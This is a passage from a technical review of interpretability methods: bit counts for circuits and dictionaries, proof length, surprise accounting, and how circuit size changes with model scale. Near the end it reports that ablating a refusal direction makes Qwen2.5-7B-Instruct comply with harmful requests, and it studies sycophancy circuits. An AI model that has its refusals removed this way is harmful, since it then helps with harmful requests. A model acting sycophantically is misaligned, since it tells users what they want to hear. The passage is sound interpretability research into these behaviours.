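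These bit counts cover only the names of the parts. Naming the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit takes about 95 bits, but those heads contain roughly 5 million weights, and the list doesn't describe what they compute. The formula gives zero bits for keeping every edge, because there is only one way to keep them all. The reader of the list must already have the network, whose 117 million weights take about 1.9 billion bits at 16 bits each.

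A circuit takes fewer bits to list when its parts follow a pattern. If 900 of the 1,000 edges lay in one easily described tenth of the graph, naming the whole circuit would take about 3,700 bits instead of 6,400. If the circuit consisted of every edge among a chosen set of heads and MLPs, the researcher could name that set instead, using at most 156 bits. Patterns can also shorten a description of what the edges compute, for instance when one rule covers several heads.

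### Which dictionary gives the shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the same principle to sparse autoencoders. They imagine a sender who wants to transmit a model's activations. The sender first lists the active features and their strengths for each token, then transmits the dictionary, which turns the list back into approximate activations. If L₀ of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, a token costs at most about

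L₀ (B + log₂ D)

They compare three ways to transmit the activations of one layer of GPT-2 small, with 7 bits per strength:

| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 features, 65 of them active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| All 768 coordinates | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last code because it multiplies 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them. The sum is 2,006 bits, which means this enormous lookup table takes fewer bits per token than the plain coordinates. It looks efficient only because the formula omits the bits needed to store the dictionary.

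Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count the dictionary's bits because the sender transmits it only once, so its share of the total shrinks as the data grow. For a narrow behavior, however, the dictionary can account for most of the total. Its 25,000 feature vectors contain 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. Using the dictionary saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the plain coordinates, so it takes about 39,000 tokens to offset the bits needed to send it. Two hundred indirect object prompts contain only about 3,000 tokens. The comparison also favors the autoencoder because it reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing.

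In a second experiment, they trained autoencoders of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. A medium-sized dictionary gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrow dictionaries had to use many small fragments per image, so they needed more bits to encode the fragments' strengths. Wide ones used few features per image but needed more bits to identify them, and the features resembled whole digits from the training set.

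Minimizing the number of active features would have favored the widest dictionary. The paper's example is two features, A and B, that sometimes occur together. A dictionary can have one entry for each feature, or it can have three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-entry dictionary has fewer active entries overall, because it uses one entry instead of two when A and B occur together.

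A separate entry for the combination of features A and B saves bits when the two nearly always occur together, but not when they are independent. If they are independent and each is active 10% of the time, two entries take 0.938 bits per input on average and three take 0.954. If they are active together 9% of the time and each is active alone 1% of the time, two entries still take 0.938 bits, but three take 0.598.

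A short code can be unreadable, like a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a reader can understand each feature separately and add the explanations together. We can use bits to rank explanations that meet this condition, but not to check whether an explanation meets it.

### Pieces of the weights

The first parameter decomposition method, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, also started from description length. For one input, the cost is

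Σ (α · rank + log₂ C)

where the sum runs over the active components and C is the total number of components. The rank is the number of simple pieces uvᵀ that make up a component. The term log₂ C pays for the component's name, and α is the number of bits for the strength of each piece.

Two pieces that are always active together take 2α + 2 log₂ C bits to describe as separate components but only 2α + log₂ C as one. Pieces merge less readily as α increases. At α = 0 they all merge into one component, which is the original network, and as α grows without limit they all stay separate.

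The 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed used an average of 205 of its 9,972 pieces per token. Naming those pieces one by one takes 13.3 bits each, or about 2,700 bits per token. Naming them as a set, as with the edges, takes about 1,400. Neither figure includes the bits needed to describe the pieces' strengths or contents.

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish two readers of such a description. Someone studying a whole dataset can receive all the pieces once and then needs only their names for each token. Someone studying a single token needs the matrices themselves, so the cost grows with their rank. Their procedure for grouping pieces into components minimizes a weighted sum of the two costs. For two equally common pieces, it favors merging them when

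α < [q / (1 − q)] · log₂(C) / 2

where q is the probability that the second piece matters when the first does, and α is now the weight on the second reader's cost. With 9,972 pieces and q = 0.5, the threshold is about 6.6. At q = 0.9, it rises to about 60.

Description length also motivates the penalty on pieces that matter on many tokens. A rounding error in a piece does damage each time the model uses it, so frequently used pieces need more precise numbers. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a piece used 16 times as often needs two more bits for each of its numbers to keep the total damage the same.

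They doubt, however, that this is the right description to shorten. They use their method to find a short description of the parameters that matter on an input, but they ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning the series of nonlinear steps from input to output. They call the parameter description a proxy and say that the field has no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

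The rotation account of addition in GPT-J shows how much it matters whether an explanation is meant to describe a behavior or how the network produces it. Its formula has 27 numbers for each of 4,587 neurons, or about 124,000 in all. That is far too long as a description of the behavior, since the addition table for numbers from 0 to 99 has only 10,000 entries. It may still be a large saving as a description of how this network produces the behavior, since each neuron has thousands of weights.

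*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of simplicity that can give different results in such a case: the number of entities, the number of bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. If the 124,000 numbers followed a pattern, a short program could generate them. But no general procedure can find the shortest program, so the third measure is hard to use in practice.

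### Proof length

Another test of an explanation is whether it saves work in proving something about the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed this idea on 151 tiny transformers that had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

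The models use a simple method. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers, multiplying the attention by about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into programs that compute a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and proved that this bound holds for any weights. The record of a program's run completes the proof for a particular model, so they estimate proof length by counting the arithmetic operations in that run.

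| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for combining worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column gives the number of values a researcher would still have to measure to describe the model's behavior if the structure assumed in the proof were correct. This number drops sharply once the proof uses even a little of the explanation.

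The first proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. The cubic proof uses the model's structure to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. If the model is right on all the simple sequences related to a larger set of sequences, it must be right on the larger set too. The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

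The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to. It groups all the numbers well below the maximum and assumes the worst case for them, which makes the proof shorter but gives a weaker guarantee.

The last two rows show that better understanding can also improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof. A crude proof takes the worst case of two quantities separately, even if no single input produces both worst cases. The trick first moves most of what the two quantities share into one of them, which removes much of the error from treating them separately. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy with a proof of about the same length.

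These proofs resemble the adversarial ablation described earlier because they set the unexplained parts to the values that do the most damage. Unlike an adversarial search, which may miss the worst combination, a valid proof has to cover it. The guarantee was generally higher for models in which attention followed the simple size rule more closely, so it partly measures how well the explanation fits each model.

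### Errors without structure

Worst-case reasoning tends to overestimate the total error when an explanation leaves many small errors. If 100 errors of 0.01 have independent random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1. A proof that can't rule out that all the errors have the same sign has to allow for a sum of 1.0. The gap can grow with depth. If each of ten layers normally leaves an error unchanged but could at worst triple it, the proof has to allow for an error about 59,000 times larger than the normal one.

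Gross and colleagues found that shortening a proof can weaken its guarantee even for a one-layer model. The matrix that determines attention is the product of several smaller matrices, and a single simple pattern describes the product well. Approximating each factor by its own simple pattern would shorten the proof. But the worst possible combination of the leftover errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became trivial.

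They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. Computing the product shows that they don't, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that computation. A researcher could therefore understand everything meaningful in a network and still be unable to prove much about it.

### Group operations and modular addition

Proofs can also help decide between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into a third. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. Two earlier papers had given conflicting accounts of how such networks work.

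In the new account, the weights contain small sets of vectors, and rearranging the objects only swaps vectors within a set. For the main example, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each hidden neuron compares one pair of vectors from a set, and the comparisons together give the correct rearrangement the highest score. The score depends only on how a candidate answer relates to the two inputs, so one argument covers many input pairs.

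To test the account, the researchers built an idealized network that follows it exactly. For each pair, their program calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealized network and how much the real network could differ. If that difference is too small to erase the lead, the program counts the pair as correct. A false explanation can therefore make the guarantee weaker but not false.

The program ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues obtained no useful guarantee from either earlier account alone. For networks with weak guarantees, the explanation may be incomplete, or the error bounds may be too loose.

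Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition had a similar gap. It covered most of the network, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that it didn't explain how the MLP computes its output. Another analysis described the MLP by listing its output for every input, which is accurate but no shorter than the original.

The paper explains the MLP as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up many thin strips. Each neuron contributes roughly one strip, and the total gives the trigonometric function that the algorithm needs. One formula covers all the neurons, however many there are. Wu and colleagues report that this explanation lets them compute bounds on the model's error in linear time.

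### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. A proof has to account for every interaction between parts, including accidental ones, and it is often very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although it would be surprising if this were false.

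ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations instead of proofs. These start from the assumption that quantities are unrelated, and they change when someone points out a connection. For the models that find the largest number, a heuristic version of the cubic proof estimated the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proof's bound, but they came without a guarantee.

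Surprise accounting measures such an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the choices in the explanation that happened to work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behavior would still be by chance, given the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs.

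| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as likely as a coin landing heads, so 256 of them take 256 bits to encode. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, which reduces this to 0.415 bits each. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE slightly, to 78%. Describing the pattern takes 15 bits and shortens the encoding of the outputs by just over 15. The last observation shows that one half is the exact opposite of the other, so one of them must be TRUE and nothing remains to explain.

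The third row shows that an incomplete explanation can be hard to judge. The pattern of NOT gates is nearly worthless by itself but essential to the full answer. A researcher who kept only findings with a large immediate benefit could discard this pattern.

Surprise accounting resembles MDL, but it scores explanations of why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE. The shortest description of the circuit's outputs is "always TRUE", which explains nothing about the gates. ARC's measure is closer to what researchers want from a circuit in a language model. Under this measure, a lookup table is good enough if a network has memorized a list of facts and no explanation has a lower total surprise.

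### What each measure requires

| Measure | What a researcher needs | Where the figures above come from |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to name a circuit | The full set of components and a circuit | GPT-2 small, 117 million parameters |
| Bits per token for features | A trained dictionary and an allowed error | One layer of GPT-2 small; images of digits |
| Bits per token for pieces of the weights | A decomposition of the whole model | A language model with 67 million parameters |
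| Two-part code for a network | An exact code for every weight | Recurrent networks of a few hundred bits |
| Proof length | A definition of the right answer and a bound on every error | Networks with one layer |
| Surprise accounting | A judgment of what would happen by chance | A circuit with 15 AND and OR gates |

The measures at the top of the table work on larger models because they mainly count the information needed to name the parts and their strengths. The last three also count the information needed to describe how the parts work or to account for unexplained behavior, and their examples here are tiny. A proof of accuracy also requires a definition of the right answer for every input, which ordinary text doesn't have. Surprise accounting doesn't need this definition, but it needs a starting assumption about chance, and changing that assumption can change the number of bits.

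Researchers have tried surprise accounting on more than the gate example. The open-source library *candle-mi 0.1.8* includes a version for ARC's AlgZoo models. ARC has since moved toward a test that depends less on how an explanation is written. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's researchers conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method based on the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. They are studying this on MLPs with random weights. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe. An explanation's length would then be justified if it made such an estimate more accurate for the same amount of computation.

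## Comparing models of different sizes

Most of the circuits described so far come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. We can draw conclusions about larger models from the sizes of these circuits only if we know how circuit size changes with scale.

A larger model can have a circuit with more edges that is still a smaller share of the model's possible edges. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads and MLPs. If the number of edges in a circuit grows only in proportion to the number of heads and MLPs, a model with ten times as many of these components has circuits with ten times as many edges, but they make up a tenth of the share they did in the smaller model. A falling share therefore doesn't show that larger models do a task with fewer parts.

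### The Pythia models

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues compared Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks. They used EAP-IG rankings to find the smallest circuit that kept 80% of the model's performance, then counted its attention heads and MLPs. The count, averaged over training checkpoints, rose with model size, with correlations of 0.9 for the later-year task, 0.72 for both indirect objects and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns.

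With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and only the correlation for the later-year task does. A correlation also doesn't measure the rate of growth. The search method may have contributed to the result too, because its starting range ran from one edge to 5% of the model's edges, and 5% is far fewer edges in a small model. The smallest model never learned the indirect object task, so its circuits for that task mean little.

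Bayat Makou and colleagues report the share of edges in their copying circuits for five of these models. Multiplying by each model's total gives the counts, and the formula for naming a set of edges gives the bits:

| Model | Heads and MLPs | Possible edges | Share kept | Edges kept | Bits to name them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 54 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 1,200 |
| Pythia-160M | 156 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 6,200 |
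| Pythia-410M | 408 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 21,000 |
| Pythia-1B | 144 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 4,400 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 408 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 14,800 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the share falls by a factor of 11 while the count rises by a factor of 5.5. The number of bits rises even faster than the count, because identifying each edge takes more bits when there are more edges to choose from.

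The number of edges in a circuit depends more closely on the model's number of heads and MLPs than on its number of parameters. Circuits in every model have between five and nine edges per head or MLP. The 1B model has fewer layers and heads than the 410M model, and its circuits are about a quarter of the size.

The pruning threshold complicates the comparison, because the researchers chose it separately for each model. Moving it by one step changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. The thresholds for the 410M and 1.4B models are one step apart, and that difference alone could explain why the larger model has smaller circuits.

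Two pairs of models share a threshold. Circuits grow from 410 edges in the 70M model to 910 in the 1B model, and from 1,410 in the 160M model to 2,260 in the 1.4B model, roughly doubling for about ten times as many parameters. But in both pairs the larger model's circuits reproduce its output less closely, so the growth would probably be steeper at equal faithfulness. The 70M model is also much worse at the task, with 30–67% accuracy depending on word frequency, compared with at least 93% for the others.

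### More parameters, same number of heads

A cleaner comparison holds the number of layers and heads fixed. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied four Qwen3 models that form two pairs, with the same number of layers and heads within each pair. Each prompt had twelve labeled sentences, and the model had to label a thirteenth. Some labels were arbitrary, such as "foo" and "bar". Others were meaningful words, either used normally or swapped.

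The researchers mean-ablated each head in the upper half of the model, one at a time, at the last token. They called a head a reader if ablating it reliably lowered the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The margin is in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in the ratio of their probabilities.

| Model | Heads tested | Readers | Share of tested heads | Summed effect of readers |
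|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 288 | 70 | 24% | 2.1 nats |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 288 | 48 | 17% | 2.6 nats |
| Qwen3 4B | 640 | 89 | 14% | 4.7 nats |
| Qwen3 8B | 640 | 103 | 16% | 5.9 nats |

The larger model has fewer readers in the first pair and more in the second. The clearest increase in readers is between the two pairs, where the number of tested heads more than doubles.

The larger models also do the task better. Averaged over the kinds of label, the intact margin rises from about 0.8 nats in the smallest model to 3.0 in the largest. Gao and Gao argue that a larger margin needs more readers because each head can add only a little to the output. In Qwen3 4B, no head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats. They also trained a 3.4-million-parameter transformer on an artificial version of the task. Its heads had no such limit, and one or two readers were enough for a margin of about 10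 nats.

Limited output can't be the whole explanation, though. In Qwen3 4B, ablating 17 of the 20 main readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare-word labels. Amplifying the other three fourfold recovered only about half the loss, and amplifying them further made things worse. The 17 readers evidently carry information that the other three lack.

The reader counts also depend on statistical power. A head qualifies if the 95% confidence interval for its effect excludes zero, so about 7 of 288 heads with no effect, or 16 of 640, would qualify by chance. Heads whose effects grow with the margin also become easier to detect.

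### Induction circuits of 3 to 11 heads

The number of induction heads barely grows with model size. In induction, a model that has seen token A followed by token B predicts B when A appears again. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for heads that attend to the token after the earlier A at least 50 times as strongly as to an average position. Xu then zeroed these heads together and measured how often the model still ranked B first. In GPT-2, Xu instead zeroed the six heads that ranked highest on another measure, three of them induction heads and three previous-token heads.

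| Model | Heads in total | Induction heads | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 144 | 3–6 | 16.1% | 0.85% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 11 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% |
| OLMoE, 1B active of 7B | 256 | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% |

The gap between the two Pythia models is partly due to the cutoff. Lowering it from 50 to 10 raises the count in Pythia-1B from 3 to 11, the same as in Pythia-410M. The heads also differ in size. Each head computes 64 numbers per token in Pythia-410M and 256 in Pythia-1B, so 11 heads in Pythia-410M compute 704 numbers per token and 3 heads in Pythia-1B compute 768. The close match may be a coincidence, but it shows how the number of heads can fall while their total size stays about the same.

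The table lists heads that the models need for the task, but these heads alone may not be enough to perform it. In Pythia-1B, ablating eight previous-token heads also reduced accuracy to zero, and none of them is among the three induction heads. The mechanism therefore includes at least 11 heads even at the stricter cutoff.

A larger problem is that the intact models are nearly always wrong on this test. Pythia-1B gets 4% right, although it scores at least 93% on the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, where five tokens repeat instead of one. As a control, Xu ablated random sets of heads in the same layers of Pythia-1B. One set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, and eight others gave between 0.65% and 28%. A score this unstable is a poor basis for comparing how many heads each model needs.

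### Animacy in four models

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, chose a task that depends more on meaning. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by a thing, such as a storm. The score was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. A model succeeded on a pair if the score was positive for the first sentence and negative for the second. All four models succeeded about equally often, and the researchers searched for circuits only on pairs where the model succeeded.

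| Model | Pairs handled correctly | Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49.5% | 1,342 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.7% | 16,806 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.9% | 4,992 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 45.1% | 12,017 | 0.86 |

Qwen's circuit contains 1.74% of its model's edges, compared with 7–13% for the others, but it has nine times as many edges as GPT-2 small's circuit. The three larger models have similar numbers of parameters, but their circuits' edge counts differ by a factor of more than three. Part of this difference comes from testing only certain circuit sizes. Llama's circuit exceeded the 85% target by seven points, so a smaller one between two tested sizes might also have met it.

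Counting necessary edges gives a different result. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.06 in every model, and no other set of 20 edges that the researchers tried reduced it nearly as much. However, the highest-ranked edges include the one from the input to the first MLP, which unrelated tasks also need in GPT-2 small, so some of the drop probably has little to do with animacy.

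On sentences from another dataset, Qwen's circuit was only 33% accurate, compared with 84% for the full model. The other three circuits scored 70–95%. Punzo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's circuit may be more sensitive to new data because it is so much smaller. However, it is smaller only as a share of its model's edges. The circuits from GPT-2 small and Gemma have fewer edges in total and did much better.

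### What else changes with size

Differences between model families can outweigh differences in size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) counted how many heads must be ablated to cause 80% of the possible damage to performance on the indirect object task. It found that this took one head in each of three Qwen2.5 models and two to five heads in three Pythia models. The paper attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, a design in Qwen2.5 in which several heads share the same keys and values. If ablation acts on the shared values, zeroing one set removes the input to several heads, so "one head" may not be the same unit in both families. The families also differ in training data.

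Larger models also contain more possible circuits for a search to find. The 1.4B Pythia model has more than 10³⁵ times as many possible sets of 20 edges as the 70M one. Some of those sets may produce the right answers by accident, as happened when pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. This would make circuits in larger models look smaller than the mechanisms the models use.

Redundancy can have the same effect, because a search needs to keep only one of several routes. Two copying circuits found for words of similar frequency shared 79.5% of their combined edges in Pythia-70M and 38.5% in Pythia-1.4B. The number of edges found by at least one of the two searches grows about sevenfold between the two models, compared with 5.5-fold for a single circuit. The lower overlap could also mean that searches make more mistakes in a larger graph.

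Retraining can roughly separate what a behavior needs from what a model happens to use. *Circuit Condensation* retrained eight models with up to 4 billion parameters to route four behaviors through fewer edges, while keeping accuracy within five percentage points. The resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than the best ones in the original weights. Some circuits in the Gemma models shrank to three edges, while GPT-2 small, which had the fewest edges to begin with, still needed 453 for subject–verb agreement. A larger model therefore doesn't always need a larger circuit. These counts exclude the weights that retraining added, which may perform part of the computation.

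Most of the tasks are also easy. Tigges and colleagues chose theirs so that small models could do them, and all but the weakest model ended training with about the same performance. A large model has little need for extra components on a task that a small one already does well. The trend could be different on harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution.

None of these comparisons includes a model with more than 8 billion parameters. In 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They traced its answers to multiple-choice questions to a small set of attention heads and MLPs that write the answer letter. Their explanation of how some of those heads find the right letter worked for ordinary labels but only partly for random ones. Researchers can evidently find important components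 in a model of that size, but a study of one model can't show how the number of components needed changes with size.

### A fairer comparison

A study designed to answer the question would need to control several things at once:

- **Models:** one family trained on the same data. Some pairs should differ in width but have the same layers and heads, and others should differ in the number of heads.
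- **Competence:** prompts that every model gets right, with similar margins. Intermediate checkpoints could help, because an early checkpoint of a large model may match the final version of a small one.
- **Unit:** the same definition everywhere. GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges if each attention layer has one shared input, and 32,491 if each head has three, so 1% of the model can mean 20 edges or 325.
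- **Search:** the same ablation and the same faithfulness levels, such as 80%, 90% and 95%, with closely spaced sizes and no cap set as a share of the model. Repeated searches would show the noise, and a nonsense task would show how small a circuit can arise by accident.
- **Harder tasks:** at least one that becomes possible only in the larger models, measured from the size at which it first works.

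The results should include counts and bits as well as shares. For example, suppose a behavior takes 410 edges in Pythia-70M. These are three possible outcomes for Pythia-1.4B:

| How the circuit grows | Edges | Share of the model | Bits to name them |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same size | 410 | 0.5% | 3,700 |
| In proportion to heads and MLPs | 3,090 | 3.8% | 18,900 |
| In proportion to possible edges | 24,900 | 30.9% | 71,900 |

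The copying circuits, with 2,260 edges, are closest to the second outcome, but their thresholds differ, and so does the models' competence. If a paper reports only the share, the first two outcomes both look like a steep fall. Even a circuit that stays the same size takes three times as many bits to specify in the larger model.

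## From one behavior to a whole frontier model

Each circuit compared so far covers one behavior. A frontier model has an unknown number of them, and the components it needs for all of them depend on how much the behaviors share. If every behavior uses a common core and each further behavior adds some components of its own, the total for n behaviors is

T(n) = C + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

C is the size of the core, and aᵢ is the number of components used by behavior i that are in neither the core nor the circuits for earlier behaviors. Reordering the behaviors changes the individual terms but not the total.

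Researchers have rough figures for a few of these terms, from sets of about ten tasks in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Nobody has measured what the hundredth or thousandth behavior adds, and there is no agreed way to count n. For example, addition could count as one behavior or as a separate behavior for each way of writing the numbers.

### What a second task adds

The most encouraging result came early, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared the indirect object task with a task about colored objects. A colored objects prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the color of the pencil. In GPT-2 medium, the two circuits contained 32 different heads and shared 25 of them. Four heads were only in the indirect object circuit and three were only in the colored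 objects circuit, so a₂ was 3 heads, or 11% of the second circuit. As in the original indirect object study, the MLPs kept running and weren't counted.

The shared heads also seemed to work the same way. GPT-2 medium got 49.6% of the color questions right, but adjusting four heads to make the circuit behave more like the indirect object circuit raised this to 93.7%.

Merullo and colleagues picked two tasks they expected to be alike. Hanna and colleagues found much less sharing among circuits at 85% faithfulness for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as agreement or the plurals of invented words, and five tested its use, such as recalling capitals or tracking which box holds an object. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits, J, as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the circuits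 are the same size, the fraction of the second circuit's edges that are not in the first is (1 − J) / (1 + J).

| Tasks | Overlap J | New edges in the second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a country's capital, and the reverse | 0.43 | 40% |
| Indirect object, colored objects, tracking boxes (average) | 0.27 | 57% |
| Median pair of tasks | 0.11 | 80% |

The last column is approximate because the circuits' average sizes ranged from 0.71% to 3.00% of a model's edges.

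The size of the core is harder to measure. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included every MLP layer, and that nearly all the edges common to all circuits ran between MLPs. They call this an "MLP backbone". Excluding it cut each circuit to half its size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. These figures can't both be for the same set of common edges, because if the same edges make up at least half of each of two circuits, the overlap must be at least a third. The researchers may have excluded more than the common edges, for instance every edge between MLPs. The smallest circuit gives a firmer limit, because the core lies inside every circuit. For these tasks, the core is therefore at most 0.71% of the edges on average, and adding tasks can only shrink it.

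Counting shared edges may understate how much the tasks have in common. When Hanna and colleagues ran one task with another task's circuit, median faithfulness was 0.11 if both tasks were about form, 0.14 if both were about use, and only 0.01–0.05 if the tasks came from different groups. Faithfulness was higher between the form tasks than across groups even though the form tasks' circuits had few edges in common.

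*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* found a similar split in Qwen3-8B and four other models. The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" overlapped relatively well, but a circuit for spelling out the same expression without calculating it was quite different, so the circuit depended more on the operation than on the wording. The paper also tested whether models use the same parser for arithmetic and language. The circuit for finding the first operation in an arithmetic expression did not work well for finding the head word of a phrase, or vice versa. The paper suggests that a small set of high-impact edges may still serve many tasks, which an unweighted count of shared edges would miss.

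*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews this literature and warns against assuming that reuse will hold or fail in a new setting. In the equation, a₂ can therefore range from about a tenth to four-fifths of a circuit, depending on the tasks and the unit.

### Refusal and sycophancy

The terms for safety-relevant behaviors are even less certain. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports that, at about 86% faithfulness, the refusal circuit needed 10,699 edges with the two-stage search, which is split at layer 15, and 21,605 with a direct search. The search method therefore changes this term by a factor of about two. Both searches relied on a known direction in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose removal makes the model comply with harmful requests.

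The smaller circuit also preserved most refusals when the model wrote whole answers. On 64 harmful prompts, the intact model refused 98% of the time, and removing the refusal direction lowered this to 31%. With only the two-stage circuit intact, the model refused 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a direct circuit of the same size.

Only 699 of the 10,699 edges come before layer 15, partly because the ablated run removed just the refusal direction and kept everything else about the harmful prompt. The count could therefore exclude much of the computation that recognizes a harmful request.

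Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was harder to capture in a circuit. A circuit of 2,998 edges carried 92% of the effect of steering the model along a sycophancy direction. Explaining what normally produces the signal along that direction took far more edges, and the largest connected circuit tested, with 14,656, had a faithfulness of 77%. Even a perfect score would have left most of the behavior unexplained, because swapping the signal alone accounted for less than a third of the difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions.

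### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers have tried to trace circuits in a production model without first fixing a list of tasks. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder and replaced the model's MLPs with it. The transcoder is a dictionary of features, each of which reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer research model, the largest dictionary had 10 million features. The replacement model's top next token matched the original model's on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

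To study a single prompt, researchers add an error node wherever the dictionary's output differs from the real output, and freeze the attention patterns. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt. An attribution graph then shows how strongly each token, feature and error node contributes to later features and to the answer.

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that the graph explains instead of from errors or pruned nodes. These are the results for one prompt about an acronym:

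| Nodes kept | 27 | 55 | 137 | 236 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The 55-node graph uses the default setting. Going from 0.58 to 0.87 takes nearly nine times as many nodes, and other circuits have similar long tails.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, using a dictionary of 30 million features. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is an informal success rate that depends on which prompts they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how much of the model they have explained.

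Some failures come from the frozen attention. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph shows that the answer "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Other failures come from the dictionary. In one disguised request for malicious code, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

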